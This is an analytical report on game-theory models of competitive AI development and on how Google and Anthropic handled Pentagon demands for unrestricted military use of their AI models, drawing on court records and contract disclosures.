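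In Gan's baseline, three competing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that sets the same research share for all three, at the level best for them jointly, lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to 6%.

Gan attributes the difference to two forces. The "contest" is competition for a commercial prize that is more likely to go to whoever finishes earlier. In the baseline, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. The "hazard externality" is the part of the danger from a developer's speed that falls on its rivals. With three similar developers, each counts only a third of the loss its speed causes.

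Gan measures the strength of these forces by how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a developer accepts it. For competing developers the answer is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this is about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule it is only *r*, or 0.25%. The hazard externality adds 0.5 percentage points to that and the contest adds 7.5.

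| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three competing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two competing developers | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers, contest half as strong | 8% | 29 months | 49% |

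The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then set κ to make that their best choice. Only the figures in the other rows are results of the model. Halving κ adds 11 months to the race, so the comparison of 18 with 69 is best read as an illustration. The common rule nearly halts capability research partly because Gan's developers lose only 0.25% a month by waiting.

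How much of the extra risk comes from the contest is also uncertain. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, those figures fall to 69% and 20%. If that chance is below about 12%, impatience and the hazard externality would push developers past the 50% research share even without the contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although those aren't estimates for a takeoff at full speed.

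One developer that holds back alone lowers the chance of catastrophe much less than a common rule does. If it cuts its research share to 0.06%, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction under the common rule. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to go slowly wouldn't hold, since each developer would gain by speeding up, and applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord of September 2026, which doesn't limit speed.

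### Can rivals slow down without a rule?

In Gan's model, developers choose a research share once and stick to it, so they can't respond if a rival breaks a promise. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time and find that restraint can sometimes hold without outside enforcement.

In their model, a safety threshold advances at a steady speed *g*, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible once either firm gets ahead of the threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If the danger is a constant rate λ whenever a firm is ahead of the threshold, and *r* is the discount rate, two firms that start level with it are each worth

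- 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) if both keep pace with safety
- 1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)) if both race.

Mutual restraint is worth more than racing when λ is greater than (1 − *g*)(α − β), the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − *g*)α, because its own profit grows more slowly while its rival's capability keeps cutting into it. Racing therefore remains stable until λ passes (1 − *g*)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, only racing is stable when λ is below 0.5, and both racing and restraint are stable when it is between 0.5 and 1. Above 1, restraint is stable and permanent racing isn't.

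In the middle range, the race is an assurance game. Firms can sustain restraint by agreeing to keep pace with safety and to race forever if either breaks the agreement. Neither firm can sustain restraint alone if its rival always races. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows until such a rival catches up gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start.

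*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. In the model, when there are more firms, a larger share of the industry's resources goes into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good.

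Dziuda explained why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches. A catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, "so, they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This is the replacement argument applied to a whole technology, and it depends on the assumption that other firms will carry on.

In all three models, firms can end up going faster than is good for them as a group, because each gains from a lead but all share the danger. The models differ on what one careful firm can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can credibly commit to slower, safer development, its rivals should slow down too, and everyone can benefit. In Gan's model, rivals slow down a little if the prize is large enough and speed up if it is smaller. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm holds back for a rival only if it expects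 the rival to hold back too.

A firm considering a public refusal should therefore ask how its rivals are likely to respond, but none of these models can predict that for a particular market. The models also don't agree on the effect of the number of competitors. Fudenberg and Koh consider only two firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more firms increase the danger, but Polborn, who co-wrote the AGI paper, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in an earlier model that is closer to the choice of projects.

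### From speed to projects

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), firms choose how tightly to restrict their technology. Looser restrictions make it more competitive but may cause a catastrophe, and the chance of one depends only on the loosest firm. A firm that is stricter than its loosest rival therefore becomes less competitive without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all firms choose the same restrictions, and choosing the loosest possible is always an equilibrium. The strictest restrictions they can sustain depend only on the firm that most wants to win, because it gains the most by loosening its own. If a small advantage is nearly certain to decide the contest, every firm drops to the minimum, even if each cares far more about avoiding a catastrophe than about winning. A small advantage is less likely to decide the contest when there are more than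 two firms, so the danger is greatest with two firms if they value winning less than they fear the catastrophe.

Polborn's restrictions resemble the limits a supplier puts in a contract. If the customer can switch easily, one firm that accepts all lawful uses may force the others to do the same. The open letter from Google and OpenAI staff warned about this. But Polborn assumes that the most permissive firm can always do the harm. If a project needs a particular supplier, that supplier's refusal can stop or delay it.

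Competition for Pentagon contracts also differs from a race with a single prize, because the Pentagon signed with several AI companies. Anthropic's head start on classified systems did not protect it once the Pentagon objected to its terms. Armstrong and colleagues' formula suggests that a firm with a large lead can keep higher standards, but only if the customer rewards capability. A lead offers much less protection when customers choose the suppliers that object least.

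The harm from a doubtful project often falls on outsiders, such as the people under surveillance. In the race models, a common rule helps the firms because a catastrophe hurts the firms themselves. Han and colleagues find similar results whether a setback hits one firm or is shared among the racers, but they don't consider harm that falls only on outsiders. Suppose the two firms in this report's first example didn't care about the harm the project did, so that each firm's loss of 3 disappeared. Each would then get 5 − 4 = 1 if both accepted and 0 if both refused, so they would have no reason to agree to refuse.

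Reducing competition wouldn't ensure that a firm makes the best decision for society. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) starts with a single firm that decides when to release an AI system that may be unsafe. The firm bears only part of the harm to society, through legal liability, and receives only part of the benefit. Its decision is best for society only if these two effects happen to offset each other. For a surveillance tool, they probably don't, because the people it watches bear most of the harm and get little of the benefit. Race models are therefore a poor guide to projects whose victims have no influence over the firm. They fit better when staff, customers or the public can penalize the firm for the harm.

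A doubtful project may also bring in money without improving a firm's technology. Gan leaves customer revenue out of the developers' final payoffs, so a contract in that model is worth only what its fee could buy. Suppose the fee bought 2% more computing power for capability research throughout the 18 months. By Gan's figures, the developer would finish about three days earlier, and its chance of winning the prize would rise from 33.3% to about 33.5%. Such a small gain gives a large developer little reason to take work it finds objectionable, unless the contract is enormous.

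Some projects do bring a technical advantage, though. Choi and colleagues point out that user interactions can provide data for improving a model and that customers may find it hard to switch once an AI system is part of their work. A consumer product that staff find manipulative could strengthen a firm's position this way, perhaps more than a military contract whose data the firm can't use. The race hardly matters to a start-up that needs the fee to survive, because it will drop out without the money.

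### Does talk of a race create one?

"We can't stop because our rivals won't" is a claim about what rivals will do, and repeating it may help make it true. Bova and colleagues mostly write "competition" rather than "race" because Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh raised concerns in 2018 about encouraging a race narrative. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post by a philosophy teacher, the arms race is the standard answer when students ask why companies are still building a technology that might destroy humanity.

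*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing isn't in anyone's interest, because international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the benefits with much less risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it to do so. Both papers are about governments, but companies can also provoke each other into racing.

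Talk makes no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, but in an assurance game, such as Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, fear of a race can be enough to start one. Choi and colleagues find cases in which both releasing early and waiting are stable. They attribute the early releases to fear of missing out and call them a race to the bottom, in which rivals keep lowering their standards because each fears losing to the others.

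Firms can see their rivals' spending and product releases, and Anthropic could see within hours that OpenAI had signed with the Pentagon. This is good evidence that rivals are competing hard, and a firm would be naive to ignore it. But it doesn't show that any of them would keep racing if the others stopped, since each may be spending because the others are. Fudenberg and Koh report that Amodei called in September 2026 for slowing frontier development and that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. If they meant it, at least some of the spending comes from distrust of rivals.

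Developers often have stronger models in-house than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh show that this makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. When the danger is moderate, restraint lasts only if the delay before release is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing rivals' capabilities could make a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to what they see, so visibility lets them deter cheating.

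Contract terms can be harder to observe than AI models. A company may announce a contract without publishing all its terms, so its rivals have to guess how much it gave up. If they overestimate, they may offer the next customer looser terms than any competitor has accepted.

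## Why did Google leave military AI work and then return?

In 2018 Google gave up a Pentagon AI contract after its employees protested. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". More than 600 employees asked it not to on the day it signed. Other firms wanted the work both times, so the presence of rivals alone can't explain why Google refused once and accepted later.

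### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to analyse drone footage with AI, because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, wanted Google more than any other company. Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of Maven, told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that Cukor first tried DeepMind and Google Brain, Google's leading research labs. When neither approach succeeded, he turned to Google Cloud, which was looking for customers. Google Cloud supplied software to detect and classify objects in the footage, and Cukor hoped it would also build a map display like Google Earth for use in war.

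Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told employees that the Maven contract was "only" for $9 million. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes internal emails with much higher figures. Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months and expected the programme's budget to grow to $250 million a year. She called the contest for the contract a "5-month long race among AI heavyweights", and another executive named Amazon as a competitor. Black also tied Maven to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, apparently meaning a planned contract worth $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon was already speeding up the security certification of Google's cloud, which Black called "priceless". Google therefore risked losing far more than $9 million by refusing Maven.

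Google's executives expected bad publicity. Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist at Google Cloud, warned that the story would be "red meat to the media" and wanted to protect the company's image as a builder of humane AI. Google worked through a contractor, ECS Federal, under terms that allowed press releases only if both sides agreed.

Journalists revealed the contract in March 2018. About 3,000 employees, and later about 4,000, signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and about a dozen resigned. The letter, which Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* prints in full, asked Google to cancel Maven and promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The employees also responded to the argument that other companies would do the work if Google refused. They wrote that the participation of Microsoft and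 Amazon "doesn't make this any less risky for Google", because Google depended on the trust of billions of users and had to compete for talent. This response was about the risk to Google and did not address whether refusing would stop the work.

On 1 June 2018 Google said it would let the contract expire the following March. Later that month Google published a set of AI principles, with four kinds of technology it would not design or deploy:

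- technology likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks
- weapons, and other technology whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help to do so
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

This was much less than the employees had asked for. Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It isn't even clear that the principles ruled out Maven, since the Pentagon insisted that analysing video from unarmed drones was not a weapons project. Under the principles, Google would also consider whether a technology was "unique or more generally available". Google could therefore be more lenient about selling what a customer could easily buy elsewhere, which gave the replacement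 argument an official place in its decisions.

### What the refusal changed

Google kept working on Maven until the contract ended in early 2019. That November, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's former director, said the Pentagon had received products it was "very pleased with", according to Breaking Defense's *Google To Pentagon* (2019). He had reason to be polite about Google's work because he was sharing a conference stage with Kent Walker, the company's head of global affairs.

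Google's software also stayed in use after its contract ended. Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, that the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms while another company maintained them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. In an email obtained by The Intercept (2019), Walker wrote that the contractor replacing Google would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service. Google's ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement.

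Cukor turned to Palantir, a data analytics company, for the map display. Palantir competed with several other firms and spent six months on a pilot of what became the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) names Microsoft, Amazon and the computer vision company Clarifai among the firms that took up work after Google left. Microsoft had been helping Maven since its early days, though, and Google's emails mention that Amazon's cloud business was already doing some of the work in 2017.

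The Pentagon signed a $480 million contract for Palantir's Maven system in May 2024 and raised it to nearly $1.3 billion a year later, with work due to finish in May 2029, according to Maher (2025), in *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B*. Spending the full amount would average about $255 million a year, almost exactly what Black had forecast for the programme in 2017. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that about 80,000 people use the system, though the estimate relies on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. American forces used the system, whose language model was Anthropic's Claude, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

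It is harder to establish whether Google's exit delayed any of this. Robert Work, who had approved Maven as deputy defence secretary, called the exit alarming and said that the technology "could easily save lives" (Bloomberg's *Ex-Defense Official ‘Alarmed’ About Google Retreat From AI Plan*). A member of the Maven team later blamed Google's resistance for the deaths of ten Afghan civilians in a drone strike during the American withdrawal from Kabul in 2021, arguing that Maven's AI would have prevented them if its deployment hadn't been delayed.

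Google's departure probably caused some delay. Cukor lost his preferred supplier, Palantir took six months to build a pilot, and Apple's purchase took away Google's algorithms. But Maven had other problems that were at least as serious. The first troops to receive its software, in Somalia, found it useless and disconnected it, and even after improvements more than half of its detections were wrong. Manson says the technology stayed unreliable for years. The claim about Kabul is true only if Google's continued help would have fixed this by 2021, the drone's operators would have been using the software, and they would have believed it. There is no good evidence for any of these.

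Google's refusal made a bigger difference to its competitors. Palantir's business with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down, and one member of the Maven team told Manson that the project "brought Palantir back to life". Palantir now owns the platform and licenses it to the military.

### The return

Google never left military work altogether. At the 2019 conference Walker called the exit from Maven a "reset" that applied to one contract. Google was already working with the Pentagon's Joint AI Center on cybersecurity, healthcare and business automation, and Walker said it was "eager to do more". He confirmed that Google would not work on weapons, but he cited its limited experience with them rather than an ethical objection.

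Google also took on Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* says the project supports Israeli surveillance and military operations in Gaza and the West Bank. Employees protested in 2024, and Google fired more than two dozen of them.

In February 2025 Google replaced its 2018 principles with a version with no list of excluded uses. *Responsible AI*, the post that announced the change, mentions neither weapons nor surveillance. Google wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies had since published common frameworks, and that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". It added that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together on AI that "supports national security".

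Two of the four exclusions survive in a weaker form. Google still promises to stay consistent with international law and human rights, and to check that benefits substantially outweigh risks. It dropped the exclusions of weapons and of surveillance beyond accepted norms. Alex Turner, a research scientist who later left Google over its Pentagon agreement, writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, insisted that the principles "haven't changed", which is hard to reconcile with the two texts.

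Even without the list, Google still turned down some military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of drones. According to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, Google officially blamed a lack of resources, but internal records showed it withdrew after an ethics review.

### The 2026 agreement

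Google was then negotiating to supply Gemini for classified work. On 27 April, more than 600 employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to reject all classified work (AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026)). This demand went further than Anthropic's two exceptions. The employees argued that Google could not enforce any limits on a network cut off from the internet because it cannot monitor what a customer does there. They also asked Google to disclose its existing military contracts and set up a permanent ethics board that included employees, according to Quartz (2026).

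Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that day as an amendment to an existing contract (Bloomberg, *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). Many employees learned of it from news stories. One DeepMind researcher told Transformer that senior managers had repeatedly assured staff that Google would not give in to the Pentagon.

Google says it remains committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The contract contains similar language, but only as a statement that the models are not intended for these uses and "should not" serve them. It gives Google no right to veto lawful operations and requires the company to help change safety settings and filters at the government's request. In an X post quoted by Transformer, Charlie Bullock, a senior researcher at the Institute for Law and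 AI, wrote that "should not" puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. He considers the terms weaker than OpenAI's, although the comparison is provisional because OpenAI has published less of its contract. The human oversight phrase could also be read as applying to surveillance, in which case even the unenforceable limit allows domestic mass surveillance with appropriate human oversight.

Google apparently wanted stricter terms. Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Google proposed conditions like Anthropic's, while the Pentagon insisted on being allowed all lawful uses.

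### Why Google changed course

Google's 2025 post gives national security as the reason, but Google had supported military work for years. Its 2018 principles promised more of it, and in 2019 Walker said that Google was "committed to the cause of national defense". By 2025, however, Google was no longer willing to rule out weapons in advance. The spread of general-purpose AI doesn't explain this change, because a company can sell a general-purpose model and still forbid its use in weapons.

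In its post, Google described competition between countries and did not mention rival companies winning defence contracts. Documents from 2026 better support the view that rivals mattered. In an internal newsletter on the day of the signing, Walker wrote that Google supported "the consensus that has emerged in the field regarding lawful use of AI". A spokesperson said Google was proud to be part of a "broad consortium" of AI labs and technology companies serving national security (Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026)). OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms.

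These statements show that Google used its rivals' choices to justify its own, not that those choices caused it to act. If The Information's report is right, though, Google behaved like a firm in an assurance game. It asked for limits and gave them up once other suppliers had accepted terms without them. But the Pentagon had also just punished Anthropic for refusing. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, notes that Google could argue that refusal now carried serious legal and business risks. The other suppliers' acceptance and Anthropic's punishment both came in the two months before Google signed, so the timing can't separate fear of rivals from fear of the customer. Neither event can explain why Google removed the list a year earlier.

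The political climate had changed before that. Manson points to the war in Ukraine, which let Maven's supporters show that the system was useful, and to the return of Maven veterans to the Pentagon under the second Trump administration. Google removed its list within weeks of that administration taking office. The timing suggests a political motive, but this is an inference, and Google would have had little reason to admit to one.

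Another possible explanation is that Google lost its clear lead in AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and could no longer be selective. This is also an inference, and Google did not give this reason in its post. Google was hardly short of money, the condition best supported by the studies of smaller firms. Its lead had not made it hard to replace either. It was Cukor's first choice in 2018, but Maven continued without it. By 2026, however, the Pentagon had several comparable models to choose from and was trying to avoid depending on one supplier, so Google probably had less power to insist on terms than it would have had as the only good option.

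Weaker staff power best explains why the two protests ended differently. Google's sales executives already wanted military work in 2017, when large contracts were in view and Amazon was competing for them, but the staff still prevailed. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had since weakened workers, and that Google had made organising harder by shutting down internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She is a critic of the company, but the dismissals over Nimbus support her account. The 2026 letter had gathered about 1,000 signatures by early May, a quarter of the 2018 total. Some employees may have been afraid to sign and others may have approved of the contract, but a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many hadn't heard about it.

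Google's move to general-purpose models also made it harder for employees to object to military work. According to Manson, many companies responded to earlier protests by letting employees who objected to government work move to other teams. That does little for people who build Gemini, since any improvement to the model may end up in military use.

Some employees have resigned instead, including a Google director who left over the contracts in June (Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*) and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, who had left by October (Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). The protesters of 2018 didn't get Google to break its contract either, but they did get it not to renew. Google may face the same decision when the 2026 agreement expires.

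## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

Anthropic lost its place on the Pentagon's systems, and within about nine weeks at least seven other companies had agreed to let the military use their technology for any lawful purpose. The government also tried to stop every military contractor from doing business with Anthropic, which threatened the company far more than losing the contract. Anthropic still kept growing. By late November 2026, two courts had disagreed about whether the government had acted lawfully.

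### Before the dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that Claude reached classified networks before its rivals because Anthropic had agreed to integrate it with software from Palantir, which was already approved for classified operations. The four July 2025 contracts, worth up to $200 million each, went to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for AI prototypes.

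Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser rules than it gives the public. Military users could use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but the rules always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Only the contract enforced these limits. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, and it couldn't change or shut down a model after delivering it.

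In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to its GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic replace all its restrictions with "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. After that, Anthropic was asking for an exemption from a general policy, which probably made it harder for officials to give way.

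### The case for and against the two exceptions

Anthropic had a different reason for each exception. On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law has fallen behind the technology. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. A surveillance programme could therefore be lawful and still be the kind Anthropic wanted to prevent.

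On weapons, he argued mainly that today's models are too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons may one day be critical to national defence and offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable, but the Pentagon declined. Anthropic might drop this exception as models improve, but its objection to surveillance would only grow stronger, because better models would make surveillance easier.

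The Pentagon held that the law and elected leaders should set the limits on military action, and that a supplier should not add its own. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda, defends this view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but objects to a supplier that stays in a critical role while reserving control over lawful uses, because commanders then can't be sure what their tools will do.

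Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, gave two examples. He said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, apparently the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Anthropic denied raising concerns about the raid, as Axios reported, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

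The phone call is the more serious example, since no commander wants to call a software company during an operation. But as Michael described it, the offer would have relaxed a ban in an emergency, so it would have restricted the Pentagon less than a ban with no exceptions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage rules.

The two sides were also talking about different kinds of surveillance. Michael said publicly that the Pentagon "does not engage in any unlawful domestic surveillance", according to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks*, but Anthropic was worried about lawful surveillance.

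### From ultimatum to designation

By the time the talks broke down, xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms. At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

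Amodei refused publicly on 26 February and pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it. Trump posted his order to federal agencies at 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, more than an hour before the deadline, and allowed the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out.

Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, which went much further than ending a contract. Taken literally, this would bar a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

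OpenAI reached its own agreement the same day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed".

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, and the company received the letter the next day. The designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive information systems. Congress created this power in 2010 to protect those systems from sabotage. Amodei said no government had ever applied the label to an American company.

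On 2 March, Michael signed a memorandum calling Anthropic an unacceptable national security threat. On the morning of 4 March, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Later that day, the press published an angry internal message in which Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the message's tone and offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the transition. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

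### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes", the standard that Anthropic had refused, but OpenAI says that it still rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. It published part of the contract on 28 February and amended it two days later:

| | What Anthropic wanted | OpenAI's published terms, 28 February | Change on 2 March |
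|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, including bulk collection of public data | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires a human | None |
| Enforcement | The contract | The contract, OpenAI's own safety filters, cloud-only access and cleared staff | None |

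Critics quickly noticed that the first version covered only private information. Location records, browsing histories and financial data from brokers can legally count as public. Anthropic had asked for an explicit ban on collecting such data in bulk, and the Pentagon had refused.

The amendment mostly closed that gap. It states that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" and explicitly covers commercially acquired data. It also bars Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA from using OpenAI's services unless they sign a new agreement. But the surveillance ban covers only intentional surveillance, so an agency that bought data to track foreigners and also collected records on Americans could argue that it had not broken the rule.

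Within days of punishing Anthropic, the Pentagon agreed to a limit in OpenAI's deal similar to one it had denied Anthropic. Criticism of the deal may have persuaded both parties to add the limit. Altman suggested another reason for the different outcomes, writing, "I think Anthropic may have wanted more operational control than we did." Personal hostility may also have mattered. Michael had called Amodei a liar, while OpenAI had avoided a public quarrel with the administration.

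OpenAI's contract is clearly weaker on weapons than what Anthropic wanted. It prohibits autonomous control only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires a human, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI says its contract fixes the current rules even if the government later changes them. But the only dated Pentagon policy in the published passage is a directive on testing weapons, and the clause on human control refers only to "Department policy".

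OpenAI relies more on technical limits than on wording. It says that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device, and that its own models run only in the cloud. This would rule out using them in a drone that has to work without a connection, but a weapon that stayed online could in principle take instructions from the cloud.

OpenAI has a stronger argument about enforcement. Anthropic's limits depended on the Pentagon keeping its word, because Anthropic could neither monitor nor stop a prohibited use. OpenAI says it runs its own safety filters and can check that nobody crosses its red lines. If so, its limits are less strict as written but easier to enforce. Outsiders can't verify this claim, because the government blacked out the whole section on system oversight before releasing the contract.

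### What the contracts show

That release came from a lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, about the July 2025 contracts and their later amendments. The agreements make it hard to divide the four companies into one that resisted the military and three that didn't.

All four, Anthropic included, agreed to build prototypes to improve "military advantage". They agreed to brief the Pentagon on their models, advise it on its AI strategy and take part in simulated crises with its staff. The Pentagon could brief them on missions and threats to guide their work. All four contracts mention refining models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems".

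Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military uses of data, told The Intercept that this casts doubt on the companies' red lines. Her point is weaker against Anthropic's exceptions, because "autonomous systems" can include much more than weapons that choose their own targets. Amodei had also said publicly that he supported nearly all military uses. But the contracts show that the companies differed little. In July 2025 they had all agreed to help the military fight better, and the later dispute was about two uses.

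The Intercept also found an OpenAI document containing a clause about models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. Its article *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the clause. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in none of its active contracts with OpenAI.

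The Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused. If OpenAI's account is right, a supplier could turn down a Pentagon term in private and keep it as a customer. The public can't check this, because neither side has released the final text.

xAI's terms are less clear. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reports that it also reached a deal for classified work, and The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release that contract. Google's agreement followed in April.

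### What refusing cost

Federal agencies began dropping Claude within hours of Trump's order. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the rest of the government, suspended all Anthropic models on its shared AI platform. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and others followed within a week. The General Services Administration put Claude back after Lin temporarily blocked the order on 26 March.

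Anthropic had more to fear from the reaction of private companies. More than 100 business customers told it they were worried about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence. Anthropic told the court that if the full restrictions stood, it could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and that its total 2026 revenue could fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had an incentive to estimate high because it was asking for emergency protection.

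The direct loss was much smaller. Anthropic's two-year Pentagon contract was worth at most about $100 million a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) puts the company's annualised revenue in February at $14 billion, about 140 times as much. By May, annualised revenue had passed $47 billion. The same report found only one other government contract with Anthropic in the public spending database, worth $18,960.

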